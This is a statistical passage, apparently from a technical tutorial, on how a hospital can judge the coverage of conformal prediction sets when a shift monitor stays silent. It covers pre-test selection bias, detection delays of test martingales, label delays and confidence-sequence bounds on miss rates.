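A block stays silent only if it has at most 9 misses in 50, so the miss rate recorded in silent periods cannot exceed 18%, however bad the system becomes. The miss rate among unlabelled patients can go higher. Each block of 50 labelled cases comes with 450 patients whose sets nobody checked. If the true miss rate is 20%, about 90 of those 450 sets miss, but a hospital relying on the record of its silent blocks would expect 67. At the same true rate, blocks that set off the alarm overstate it, showing 24% misses on average.

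A monitor that bets on small p-values selects in the same way. The bias also affects anything else the hospital computes from the same labels. If the hospital recalculates the threshold after an undetected shift, using cases from silent periods, those cases will contain too few high scores, so the new threshold will be too low and the prediction sets too small.

One correction is to keep some labels away from the monitor. The hospital could send a random half of its reviewed cases to the monitor and use the other half only for the record of misses. If cases are independent, the held-back cases miss at the true rate of 20% even in silent blocks, because they didn't affect whether the block was trusted. The monitor would detect shifts more slowly, since it would get 10 labels a day instead of 20.

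### Tests for parallel trends in economics

Economists have long trusted an analysis only after a test of its main assumption found nothing wrong, and they have studied the consequences in detail. They do this with difference-in-differences, a method for estimating the effect of a policy. For example, when some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, a researcher could compare the change in the share of people with insurance there with the change in states that did not expand it. The comparison is valid if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, an assumption known as parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers test whether the groups moved in parallel before it began.

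Trusting a calibration only while a shift test stays silent makes the shift test a pre-test, a test of an assumption whose result decides whether to use an analysis that relies on that assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) lists three problems with pre-tests: the test often has low power, selecting on its result distorts the later analysis, and a researcher whose data fail the test may still need to learn about the policy being studied.

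Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, measured the first two problems in published research. Roth searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with the plot that researchers use for this test. Of these, 12 had the data and other details needed for the study, and none of the 12 discussed how large a difference in trends its data could rule out.

For each paper, Roth simulated data with the same number of periods and the same precision of estimates, adding a straight-line difference in trends just steep enough for the pre-test to detect it half the time. A 95% confidence interval for the average effect should miss the true value 5% of the time. With the added trend, the intervals missed it between 9% and 76% of the time, depending on the paper. Among only the datasets that passed the pre-test, the range was 9% to 87%. Restricting to those datasets raised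 the miss rate in nine papers, in one case from 49% to 75%, and lowered it in two, in one case from 49% to 28%.

The first range depends only on the pre-test's power. With one period before the policy and one after, equally precise estimates and no real effect, a straight-line trend pushes both estimates equally far from zero. If the pre-test detects the trend half the time, the interval for the policy's effect also excludes the true value half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

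Selection accounts for the change after passing. Roth's formula for the average estimate among datasets that pass is

true effect + bias from the trend + b × (average pre-policy estimate among passes − its true value),

where b is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the pre-policy one. Suppose both have a standard error of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the trend moves the pre-policy estimate to −1.96 and the post-policy estimate up by 1.96. The pre-test passes when the pre-policy estimate lies between −1.96 and 1.96, which happens half the time. Among those passes it averages −1.16, which is 0.80 too close to zero. Half of this error carries over, and the bias in the estimated effect grows from 1.96 to 2.36.

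Roth proves that passing the pre-test increases the bias whenever the difference in trends keeps growing in one direction, provided the estimates have equal variances and equal positive correlations. In the simulations based on the 12 papers, again with trends that the pre-test detects half the time, selection increased the bias in the average effect by up to 48% and the bias in the first period's effect by up to 103%. When trends were parallel, selection did no harm, and the intervals after a pass missed the true value only 1% to 5% of the time.

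Only part of this applies to the hospital. The estimates before and after a policy share a baseline period, so they share random error. Given the calibration set and any shift, the next patient shares no random error with the patients the monitor has already ranked. Low power therefore affects the next patient's risk directly, while the added bias from selection affects the miss record and any threshold computed from the monitor's own labels.

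Roth also considers what happens if journals publish only studies that pass the pre-test, which removes some of the studies with biased designs. Compared with publishing everything, this multiplies the average bias by two factors, the relative change in the share of biased studies and the relative change in their average bias. With π = 0.2 and the weak monitor's power of 0.3, the first factor is 0.156/0.2, or 0.78. Screening would then increase the average published bias if it raised the average bias among biased studies by more than about 29%.

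Roth points out two limits of these figures. The survey covers only papers that journals accepted, and journals may favour studies whose weak tests found nothing. The main simulations also use straight-line trends. A difference that accelerates after the policy would be harder to detect in advance, and one that levels off would be easier.

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, got a slightly different result from a later simulation, which generated data with no policy effect but with a difference in trends of 0.10 standard deviations per period. The analysis reported an effect in 71.7% of all datasets and in 24.9% of those that passed the pre-test, against a nominal 5%. The pre-test thus cut the false positive rate by about two thirds in this design, but a reader who trusted the 5% after a pass would still underestimate the error rate by a factor of five. Ghose Chowdhury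 recommends reporting the estimate whatever the test result, along with an analysis of how sensitive the estimate is to different trends.

### Whether checking an assumption can break it

Selection can break an assumption that was true to begin with. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, calls this the misspecification paradox. If a statistician keeps only datasets that pass a check, their observations are no longer independent, because when most of a dataset is borderline, the last observation has to fit well for the dataset to pass. In the gate that counts misses, suppose the first 49 cases of a block include nine misses. If we know the block was silent, we also know that case 50 was not a miss.

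Hennig expects this to do little harm in many situations where the assumption held before the check. Among the hospital's blocks, for example, keeping only the silent ones lowers the average miss rate only from 10% to 9.7%. A false assumption is the greater danger, because passing the check does not make it true, and the method that relies on it may work no better than before, or worse.

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has replied that the paradox is harmless if the check is independent of the main question. Hennig discusses this reply in a contribution to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019). *All Models Are False*, a chapter of the book under review (Mayo, 2018), gives an example of checking a model through something whose distribution is known. If trials are independent with a constant chance of success,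 then for a given number of successes, every order is equally probable. A researcher can test whether successes cluster by looking only at their order, and estimate the chance of success from their number. *Is it impossible to commit Type I errors in statistical significance tests?* (2020), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, adds that the model need not be exactly right, as long as the reported error probabilities are close to the actual ones.

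Hennig accepts the argument but replies that the vast majority of checks are not exactly independent of the main question, so somebody has to work out their effect case by case.

Whether conformal prediction meets Mayo's condition depends on the monitor. A test martingale with a growing pool uses only the order of arrival, so as long as patients are exchangeable and the threshold comes from the same pool, it meets the condition exactly. A gate that counts misses does not, because the number of misses is what the hospital wants to know. After a shift, the order of the cases carries information about their scores, so the martingale loses its independence too. Mayo's reply therefore applies only when no shift has occurred, and offers no protection against a shift that the monitor missed.

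Checking an assumption before choosing a method can still help. In *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023) reviewed studies of this practice and found much of that literature surprisingly critical of it. Many of those studies looked separately at data that satisfied the assumption and data that violated it. Shamsudheen and Hennig instead let each dataset satisfy the assumption with some probability. For a range of such probabilities, checking first gave more power than either always using the method that needs the assumption or always using one that does not.

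By the same reasoning, the gate is most useful to a hospital that is unsure whether shifts will occur and has a reasonable fallback after an alarm. If shifts almost never happen, most of the gate's alarms will be false, and if they are nearly certain, the hospital should not be using the old calibration at all. Hennig also suggests that many checks perform poorly partly because statisticians have put little effort into tests aimed at the particular violations that harm the method being used. For the hospital, such a test would look for a rise in misses rather than any departure from exchangeability.

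### An added assumption that makes passing count

The most direct defence of pre-tests comes from Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*. They accept the criticism of conventional tests but argue that researchers who look at earlier trends are relying, usually without saying so, on a link between the past and the future. They state this link as an assumption, which they call conditional extrapolation:

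if S_pre ≤ M, then S_post ≤ S_pre.

Here S_pre measures how far the two groups departed from parallel trends before the policy, S_post measures the same departure afterwards, and M is the largest departure the researcher is willing to accept. Under the assumption, if the earlier departures were within M, the later ones are no larger than the earlier ones. If the earlier departures exceeded M, the assumption puts no limit on the later ones. The researcher therefore needs the pre-test to find out which case applies.

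The test passes if the estimated departure is at most M. The researcher then reports an interval centred on the usual estimate but wider, extending on each side by

κ × (estimated S_pre) + a margin for sampling error.

The known number κ converts departures in single periods into the largest possible bias in the average effect. If S_pre is the largest single departure and the study follows the policy for four periods, κ is 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that in large samples these wider intervals contain the true effect at least 95% of the time among datasets that pass the test. In their simulations with 100 people in each group and period, the wider intervals had the right coverage when the assumption's condition held, while conventional intervals contained the true effect too rarely. When earlier departures exceeded M and later ones were ten times as large,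 neither kind of interval had the right coverage.

Besides conditional extrapolation, the proof assumes that the true departure is below M by more than the sampling error of its estimate. Otherwise, whether the data pass the test depends on chance, and the selection problem returns. Mikhaeil and Harshaw call this requirement the biggest drawback of their method, but expect it to matter little in practice because M will usually be fairly large.

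A hospital could adapt the idea by setting M at 5 percentage points above the planned 10% miss rate. It would assume that if the excess in past labels was no greater than M, the excess among current patients is no greater than it was in the past. Suppose 60 of the latest 500 labelled cases were misses. The estimated excess is 2 points, so the check passes, and the hospital reports a miss rate of at most about 14.4%, which is the observed 12% plus 2.4 points for chance. If the true excess were 4.5 points, the same check would fail more than a third of the time, and the miss rate observed among passes would again be misleadingly low.

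The assumption is plausible for slow changes that level off, but it fails for a new microbial strain or an overnight software update, where past data contain no trace of the problem. Mikhaeil and Harshaw acknowledge that conditional extrapolation is no easier to verify than parallel trends. The hospital still gains a statement of what it has to believe and a reported miss rate that rises when past labels look worse, whereas the plain gate reports 90% coverage until the alarm.

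### Selecting patients and selecting periods

Most conformal methods for selection deal with choosing patients. Suppose the hospital simplifies its model to two answers, urgent or not urgent, and acts only on sets with a single answer. A set with both answers cannot miss, so if half of the 200 daily patients get a single answer and 20 sets miss, all 20 misses fall among those 100 patients. The sets cover 90% of patients overall but only 80% of the patients the hospital acts on.

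Some selection rules are easy to correct for. If the hospital uses the sets only for patients over 75, it can compute the threshold from only the calibration patients over 75. With 120 of these, the threshold becomes the 109th smallest of their scores. The 90% coverage then applies to the selected group, because the new patient is exchangeable with calibration patients who passed the same rule. Acting only on sets with a single answer is harder to correct for, because the threshold determines which sets those are.

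Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, handle both kinds of rule as data arrive. Their method, OnlineSCI, extends adaptive conformal inference by changing the threshold only after selected cases. With a step size of 0.05 and a target of 10%, a miss on a selected case raises the threshold by 0.045 and a covered case lowers it by 0.005. Cases outside the selection leave it alone. For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step γ, the proportion of misses among the first N selected cases is at most

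α + (1 + γ)/(Nγ).

With γ = 0.05 and N = 1,000, this is 12.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of data, including one with shifts. It is weaker for the shrinking steps Humbert and colleagues recommend, which let the threshold settle when conditions are stable. If the first step is 1 and later ones shrink at their default rate, the bound after 10,000 selected cases still allows 20 percentage points above the target.

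OnlineSCI's selection rule may use the whole history of the data, so "the monitor has not alarmed" qualifies as a rule. But this does not solve the hospital's problem, because the gate accepts every case until the first alarm and none afterwards. Among the trusted cases, OnlineSCI therefore behaves like a version of adaptive conformal inference that stops at the alarm. The bound on misses comes from the moving threshold, and the monitor's silence adds nothing to it. Selection would matter more if the gate could reopen after an alarm.

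The bound requires OnlineSCI to keep adjusting its threshold and to receive the true answer for each selected case before it handles the next one. The hospital also fails to meet these conditions, because its threshold stays at 0.82 and it gets only one label in ten, two weeks late.

Even when labels arrive promptly, the bound limits only an average over trusted cases, so a year with 5% misses could offset a month with 40%. Humbert and colleagues therefore also study the probability of a miss given selection and everything that happened before, which is much closer to what a nurse needs to know during a silent period. They show that this probability approaches α under further assumptions, chiefly that the data keep the same distribution or settle into a stable pattern. They suggest restarting the method when a changepoint detector finds a shift, but they give no guarantee for the period after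 a shift while the detector is still silent.

To correct for the selection of periods as it can correct for age, the hospital would need a calibration set of periods. Each period would be a complete run of the monitor, with or without a shift, and the hospital would compare its current silent run with past runs that also stayed silent. Its 1,000 calibration cases all come from before launch, so here they count as one period. A network of several hundred similar hospitals could come closer if it reviewed enough patients at each site where the monitor stayed silent to learn how many prediction sets missed the true label.

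## Working out how large a shift the monitor would miss

A single hospital has no such network, but it can measure its monitor's power and should do so before relying on the gate. That power determines how far the monitor's silence should lower the hospital's estimate of the chance of a shift. The hospital needs to identify the smallest shift that would do real harm and calculate how long even an ideal monitor would take to detect it. It can then add shifts of that size to stored cases, run the monitor on them, and report the share of runs in which the monitor has raised an alarm by each day.

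### The delay of an ideal bettor

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model* treats a shift as harmful only if it raises the error rate by more than a tolerance the user sets in advance, as an absolute amount or a proportion. For the hospital, the natural error rate to use is the miss rate. A rise from 10% to 15% would add ten misses a day.

Imagine a bettor who knows when the shift happens and what the new miss rate q will be, but learns only whether each labelled case was a miss. The best strategy multiplies wealth by q/0.1 after a miss and by (1 − q)/0.9 after a covered case. With q = 0.2, a miss doubles the wealth and a covered case costs a ninth of it. The bet is fair while the miss rate is 10%, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. After the shift, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average per case of

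KL = q ln(q/0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.9).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution become distinguishable from data from another. The alarm threshold is 1/δ, so the bettor needs about ln(1/δ)/KL labelled cases to reach it. For δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3.0.

| Miss rate after the shift | KL | Labelled cases to alarm | Days to alarm | Excess misses by then |
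|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0444 | 67 | 17 | 350 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 245 | 26 | 260 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 1,425 | 85 | 340 |

The days include the 14-day wait and the time to collect labels at 20 a day. The last column is the number of days times the extra daily misses among all 200 patients.

A shift to 12% causes about as many excess misses before detection as a shift to 20%. For small rises, KL is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so halving the rise quadruples the number of labelled cases needed to detect it. Daily excess misses only halve, so the total while labels accumulate doubles. A rise to 11% would take about 5,550 labelled cases, or 291 days, to detect and cause about 580 excess misses. Very large shifts also cause many excess misses because labels arrive late. A rise to 40% needs only ten labelled cases, but about 870 excess misses occur before their labels arrive.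 A rise to about 14.5% causes the fewest excess misses, 260.

These figures also assume that the bet is tuned to the true rate, q. If a bet is tuned to 20%, its log wealth falls on average whenever the true rate is below about 14.5%, so it will usually miss a rise to 12% however long it runs. A bet tuned to 12% detects a rise to 20% but needs about 160 cases instead of 67. Splitting the initial wealth equally between the two bets lowers log wealth by at most ln 2, which adds about 16 cases to the delay at 20% and 330 at 12%.

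### Power by a given day

The delays in the table are averages, and individual delays vary widely. For a rise to 20%, the standard deviation is about 60 labelled cases, nearly as large as the mean. To interpret the monitor's silence on a given day, a hospital therefore needs the probability of an alarm by that day. The next table approximates these probabilities for the ideal bettor by treating log wealth as a random walk with a steady drift.

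| Miss rate after the shift | Day 21 | Day 28 | Day 42 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15% | 35% | 70% | 92% | over 99% |
| 12% | under 1% | 3% | 18% | 67% |

The count of days starts at the shift, so six weeks without an alarm would be strong evidence against a rise to 15% that began six weeks ago, but almost no evidence against a rise to 12%.

A better test could not change this much. The power of any test exceeds its false-alarm probability by at most the total variation distance between the data with and without the shift. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance for n independent cases to

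√(n × KL/2).

For 200 miss indicators and a rate of 12%, this is √(200 × 0.0021/2), or 0.46. No test with a 5% false-alarm probability can therefore have power above about 0.51. The true limit is lower. The best rule that counts misses among the 200 cases raises an alarm at 28 or more, and its power is about 0.22.

The same inequality gives a minimum number of labels. A test at the 5% level with 80% power needs a distance of at least 0.75, so it needs at least 1.125/KL labeled cases. For a rise to 12%, that is 535 cases, or almost 27 days of reviews. If the hospital wants 80% power within two weeks of the first labels, it has to review more patients or raise the smallest shift it counts as harmful.

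### Replaying stored cases with a shift added

Formulas describe an ideal bettor, but the hospital also needs to know how its own monitor behaves. It can test the monitor on cases whose labels it already has.

1. Shuffle the stored cases, which removes any real shift, and run the monitor on them many times. At most about 5% of these runs should end in an alarm.
2. In a second series of runs, add a shift at launch, after three months or after a year.
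3. Keep the real share of reviewed cases and the real label delay.
4. Among runs with no alarm before the shift, plot the share that have raised an alarm by each later day.

With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a power near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points.

The simplest way to add a shift is to draw stored misses more often, so that they make up 15% of the stream instead of 10%. Of all shifts that raise the miss rate to a given level, this one is the hardest to detect. The scores of misses and of covered cases each keep their old distribution, so the ranks add no information beyond which cases were misses.

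Such a replay can expose a badly chosen bet. Suppose misses rise to 20% in this way. The average p-value falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, so a monitor that bets on the average p-value gains evidence slowly. Its best fixed bet, ε of about −0.5, needs about 230 labelled cases to detect the shift, compared with 67 for the ideal bettor. The more aggressive ε = −1 needs about 2,800, because its losses on covered cases nearly cancel its gains on misses.

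Real shifts often bring in a new kind of case, which a hospital can imitate by holding out a group of patients. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) used such splits to study classifiers that answer only when their estimated risk is low, with an error budget that should hold in at least 90% of calibrations. The paper split the same data either at random or so that the test data contained only groups absent from calibration. In simulated data, the certified rules exceeded the budget in at most 1% of random splits but in 9% to 30% of grouped splits. Since the data and rules were the same, the difference came from the shift.

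The choice of group mattered a great deal. In the experiment on detecting AI-generated images, one rule with a 20% error budget never exceeded that budget when the test data included at most one of the three hardest image generators. It exceeded the budget in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. The hospital should therefore hold out one group at a time, such as ambulance arrivals or patients from one referring clinic, and report a separate power curve for each.

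### New cases in the reference pool

The ideal bettor knows that the old miss rate was exactly 10%. A monitor with a growing pool can only compare new cases with that pool, so after a shift the evidence from each new case is multiplied by roughly the square of the fraction of the pool that predates the shift.

For a shift at launch, when the pool holds 1,000 old cases, dilution limits the total evidence the monitor can collect to about what 1,000 undiluted cases would provide. Detecting a rise to 20% takes 67 undiluted cases, or about 74 with dilution. For a rise to 15%, the number goes from 245 to about 340. A rise to 12% would take 1,425 undiluted cases, which is over the limit, so the monitor's average log wealth levels off at about 2.0, short of the 3.0 required. The monitor may still alarm by chance, but waiting longer hardly helps.

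The fixed-reference monitor of Shaer and colleagues, called the conditional conformal test martingale, avoids this dilution but charges a fee for every bet, to allow for an unusual reference set. Apart from a scaling constant, it multiplies wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5) − |ε|w,

where w is the width of a confidence band around the reference distribution. With 1,000 reference cases and a 90% band, w is about 0.039. The wealth grows steadily only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5 by more than that.

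In the simulations of Shaer and colleagues, a whole bell curve moves by one or two standard deviations. The deduction is small compared with a signal that large, and their method detected the change sooner than the method with a growing pool. On photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions, it did better when it had at least about 500 reference images. The hospital's harmful shifts are much smaller. If misses rise to 15% in the way that is hardest to detect, the average p-value moves by 0.025, so the deduction exceeds the gain and the wealth does not grow. The hospital would need more than 2,400 reference cases to detect that rise at all. If misses rise to 20%, the average moves by 0.05, and an alarm would take about 4,400 labelled cases.

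Liu and colleagues show that, because the band can also be wrong, a 5% limit combined with a 90% band allows a total false-alarm probability of up to 14.5%. The probability of a miss given silence is then at most 0.1/0.855, or 11.7%.

The predictive rank martingale of Kuang and Xia needs no penalty. It bets on the difference between the new rank and the average predicted by their exact formula for the next rank given the earlier ones. When they repeated nine simulations from Shaer and colleagues with 1,000 calibration cases, their method reached 80% power with 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale and 11% to 42% fewer than the growing pool.

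The predictive rank martingale's advantage was larger with small reference sets. On corrupted photographs with only 20 reference images, it reached 80% power after 28 images and the growing pool after 176, while the conditional martingale did not reach it within 5,000. With 50 reference images, the three methods needed 20, 40 and 94 images respectively.

Some dilution remains even with a fixed reference set. After a shift, the formula for the next rank gradually adapts to the new ranks, so the average payoff of each bet falls. With 1,000 calibration cases, the average payoff has roughly halved after 1,000 monitored cases.

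Kuang and Xia prove that every monitor whose false-alarm limit holds for all distributions has a ceiling of this kind. If the shift comes at launch, the monitor's only information about the old distribution is the calibration set, and further monitoring adds only cases from the new one. Its power therefore cannot exceed that of the best test designed with both distributions known and applied to the calibration set alone. With 1,000 calibration cases and the hardest-to-detect form of a rise from 10% to 12%, this ceiling is about 63%, however long the monitor runs.

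A monitor that tests the miss rate directly against 10% isn't subject to the ceiling, because the test doesn't depend on what the old patients were like. It will also raise an alarm if the calibration set was unrepresentative by chance and the miss rate has been 12% since launch, which is useful to a hospital concerned about coverage.

### Wealth lost before the shift

Dilution is worst for early shifts. After a quiet year, the pool contains 8,300 old cases, so new cases change it slowly, but by then the monitor has lost much of its wealth.

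The ideal bettor in the first table starts betting at the moment of the shift, which no real monitor can do. A bettor that starts at launch and bets on a rise to 20% loses 0.037 in log wealth per labelled case while nothing changes, or 268 over a year of 7,300 cases. If the rise to 20% then happens, it gains 0.044 per case and needs about 6,100 cases, or ten months, to raise an alarm. Each day before the shift adds 0.83 days to the delay.

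Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that delays can grow in proportion to the quiet period, even for a bettor with exactly the right bet for the new distribution. In their example, the delay is at least about 9% of the quiet period. For the conditional martingale, Liu and colleagues measured a median delay of 24 observations when a bell curve moved by one standard deviation at the start, and 216 when it moved after 4,000 quiet observations.

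Both papers solve the problem by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times. Each leaves its share unbet until it starts, so the one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. Because the shares add up to 1, the total wealth still obeys the 5% limit over an unlimited run. However, each bettor starts with very little. With the shares that Liu and colleagues use, the one that starts after 7,300 cases holds about 1.2 millionths of the total, so it needs an extra 13.6 in log wealth.

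The next table compares how many labelled cases are needed to raise an alarm. The last column combines the ideal bet with these shares and does not account for dilution.

| Miss rate after the shift | Ideal bettor starting at the shift | Growing pool, shift at launch | Restarting bettor, shift after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67 | 74 | 375 |
| 15% | 245 | 340 | 1,360 |
| 12% | 1,425 | no alarm on average | 7,900 |

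At 15%, the restarting bettor takes 82 days, including the wait for labels, and about 820 excess misses occur in that time. This is still far better than betting continuously from launch. Liu and colleagues simulated shifts after 4,000 quiet observations. To detect 90% of them, the restarting method took 72 observations and the conditional martingale took 245. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the restarting method detected 82% of shifts within 100 images, and the older methods detected none that quickly.

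No method can fully avoid the delay caused by not knowing when the shift starts. Liu and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a fixed limit, the worst-case delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the shift time, divided by KL, even for a monitor that knows both distributions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give a method that achieves this rate asymptotically without knowing either distribution.

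A hospital should test its monitor on data shifts that begin long after launch as well as on early ones. A power curve measured only with shifts that begin at launch would greatly overstate how sensitive the monitor is after it has been running for a long time.

### Late, missing and selected labels

For a rise to 20%, 280 of the 350 excess misses happen during the 14-day wait for the first label. Halving the wait would reduce the total to about 210, while reviewing twice as many patients would reduce it only to about 310. For a rise to 12%, doubling the reviews would help more, cutting excess misses from 340 to 200, while halving the wait would cut them only to 310. How the hospital should spend money on labels therefore depends on the smallest shift it considers harmful.

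If labels arrive late enough, the monitor may be useless in practice. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that raises an alarm when a classifier's precision falls more than 5% below its baseline. With immediate labels, the detector raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall, but with delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised none within the simulated period.

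According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the ordinary estimate is out of date but otherwise accurate when neither the labelling delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model or the true label. The same then holds for the monitor's estimate. If the choice depends on the model's decision or the true label, the estimate is biased, and waiting does not correct it.

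Suppose that difficult cases often remain unresolved, so a miss is half as likely as a covered case to receive a label. If the true miss rate rises to 20%, only 11.1% of the labelled cases are misses (0.10/0.90). Even a bettor tuned to that rate would need about 4,500 labelled cases to distinguish it from 10%, whereas 67 would be enough to detect the rise to 20% if every case were labelled. A replay that uses only cases with complete labels would not reveal this problem, so the hospital should remove labels from the replay in the same pattern as they go missing in practice.

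The hospital can choose cases deliberately without biasing its estimate of the error rate if it knows the probability of choosing each case and corrects for it. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) shows how to combine groups of cases sampled with different probabilities into an unbiased estimate, often with less error than a random sample of the same size would give.

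Suppose 40 of the 200 daily patients are uncertain cases with a 30% miss rate, and the other 160 have a 5% miss rate, so the overall rate is 10%. Reviewing seven uncertain patients and 13 others, and weighting each group by its true size, reduces the variance of the estimated miss rate by about a fifth compared with reviewing 20 patients drawn at random. Without the weights, the estimate would average 13.75% on an ordinary day, and a monitor using the raw counts would eventually raise a false alarm.

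### Shifts that leave the scores unchanged

A monitor can also miss a very large change, because a conformal p-value depends on a case only through its score. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example with an input X and an answer Y, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. The score is the true probability density of Y given X, the ideal score for prediction. It depends only on how far Y is from its expected value, X/2.

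After 10,000 cases, the means of X and Y move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), so far that the old and new data don't overlap. But the expected value of Y for an input near 20 was already about 10, so Y − X/2 has the same distribution as before. The p-values therefore remain uniform, and the Simple Jumper's wealth declines as it would without a shift. When the means instead move only to (2, 2), Y is on average 1 higher than expected for its X, and the wealth ends above 10²⁵⁵.

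The delay formula explains the difference. For the move to (20, 10), the KL divergence between the old and new data is 200, so an ideal bettor who saw the raw pairs would need only one case to detect the shift. But the divergence between the old and new scores is zero. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that scoring the data can never increase the divergence, and that it preserves all of it only if the score determines how much more probable each case is under the new distribution than under the old. A score that works well for prediction may not meet this condition.

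Failing to detect such a shift is mostly harmless for someone who relies on the calibration. A prediction interval misses the true value when that value's p-value is α or less, so coverage stays at 90% as long as the p-values stay uniform. In Hallberg Szabadváry's simulation, the prediction intervals were no wider after the move to (20, 10) and remained valid, so no alarm was needed to protect coverage.

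The argument requires the monitor to use labelled cases and the same score as the prediction sets. A monitor that uses only the inputs can fail in the opposite way. The table compares the two monitors on the same example, with coverage calculated for a 90% interval that stays fixed after the shift. In the third row, the answers shift and the inputs stay unchanged.

| New means of X and Y | Monitor of labelled scores | Monitor of X alone | Coverage |
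|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | silent | alarm | 90% |
| (2, 2) | alarm | alarm | 69% |
| (0, 1) | alarm | silent | 69% |

In the third row, the input monitor's power equals its false-alarm probability, however many patients it processes.

Monitoring inputs avoids the wait for labels, and Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) give another reason for it in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*. They argue that a monitor of outcomes gives a warning only after performance has fallen, and they compare gradual change to a bolt that slowly loosens but holds until it suddenly drops out. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to reduce alarms about harmless changes by measuring how much predictive models disagree on new inputs. They tested this on a large hospital dataset.

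Silence from an input monitor is much weaker evidence of coverage than silence from a monitor of labelled scores. One common approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence, but according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), these estimates are typically too high when the relation between inputs and answers changes.

A second paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026), shows that a martingale based on a confidence score can miss a complete change in the inputs. The score was the highest class probability from a classifier trained on handwritten digits, which needs no labels. The experiment replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter that received almost the same confidence from the classifier. The martingale's path was indistinguishable from its path on digits, although every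 image was now a letter and the classifier could output only digits. The martingale quickly detected an ordinary stream of letters without this matching.

Monitoring labelled scores can also miss a change within one group of patients, because uniform p-values protect coverage only on average. Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients are children, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 46% among children but falls to 6% among adults. The overall miss rate is still 10%, and if the overall distribution of scores is also unchanged, the monitor has no power to detect the change. To detect it, the hospital would need a separate monitor for children, which would receive only about two labels a day.

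## Requiring positive evidence of coverage instead of silence

The hospital can avoid interpreting silence by requiring evidence of coverage. It chooses a tolerated miss rate, say 15%, and lets nurses rely on the prediction sets only while the labelled cases show that the average miss rate is below it. There are no labels on the first day after launch, so nurses cannot rely on the sets yet, whereas they could under a rule that waits for an alarm.

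Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, make the same distinction when choosing among several conformal procedures. They compute an interval for each procedure's average miss rate, then certify the procedure if the whole interval is below the limit and rule it out if the whole interval is above. They treat the rest as only possibly acceptable, including any procedure with no labelled cases, since its interval contains every rate. They write that "failure to reject infeasibility is not evidence of feasibility". A silence gate would accept these undecided procedures along with the certified ones, whereas the reversed gate would accept only those certified from labelled cases.

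In the earlier example of 1,000 hospitals, 200 had a shift, and a monitor with a power of 0.3 stayed silent in 140 of them. If all 200 shifts had kept the miss rate above the tolerated level since launch, a reversed gate with a 5% error limit would ever open in only about 10 of those hospitals, however few labels they had. Too few labels would instead keep the gate closed in many of the 800 hospitals with acceptable miss rates. While the gate is closed, the model therefore has to keep producing sets in the background, and clinicians have to keep reviewing cases, to collect the evidence needed to open it.

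### A bound that allows the miss rate to change

The hospital needs an upper limit on the average miss rate that stays correct however often someone checks it. A confidence sequence provides one. It is a series of confidence intervals, updated after each case, that are all correct at once with a stated probability.

For each labelled case, let Z be the realised miss (1 or 0) and ν the true miss rate. Nobody observes ν, but Z equals ν on average. After N cases, the difference

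D = (ν₁ + … + ν_N) − (Z₁ + … + Z_N)

therefore behaves like a gambler's balance in a fair game. The game stays fair when the miss rate changes, because each step compares Z with the rate for that same case. For this reason the method needs no assumption about when or how the distribution shifts.

For any fixed positive λ, the quantity exp(λD − λ²N/8) starts at 1 and does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to 5%, which puts a limit on D. A single λ gives a tight limit only near one sample size, so Fang considers a formula that averages over many values, called the normal mixture margin. With S misses in N cases, the average true miss rate is at most

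[S + √(2(N/4 + ρ) ln(1 + √((N/4 + ρ)/ρ)/(2δ)))] / N

for every N at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant ρ has to be fixed in advance, and Fang's simulations use 20.

Suppose the hospital has counted 50 misses in 500 labelled cases. With δ = 0.05, N/4 + ρ is 145, the logarithm is 3.33 and the square root is 31.1. The bound is (50 + 31.1)/500, or 16.2%, so a gate with a tolerated level of 15% stays closed. An ordinary 95% bound, valid for a single check at 500 cases, would be about 12.5%.

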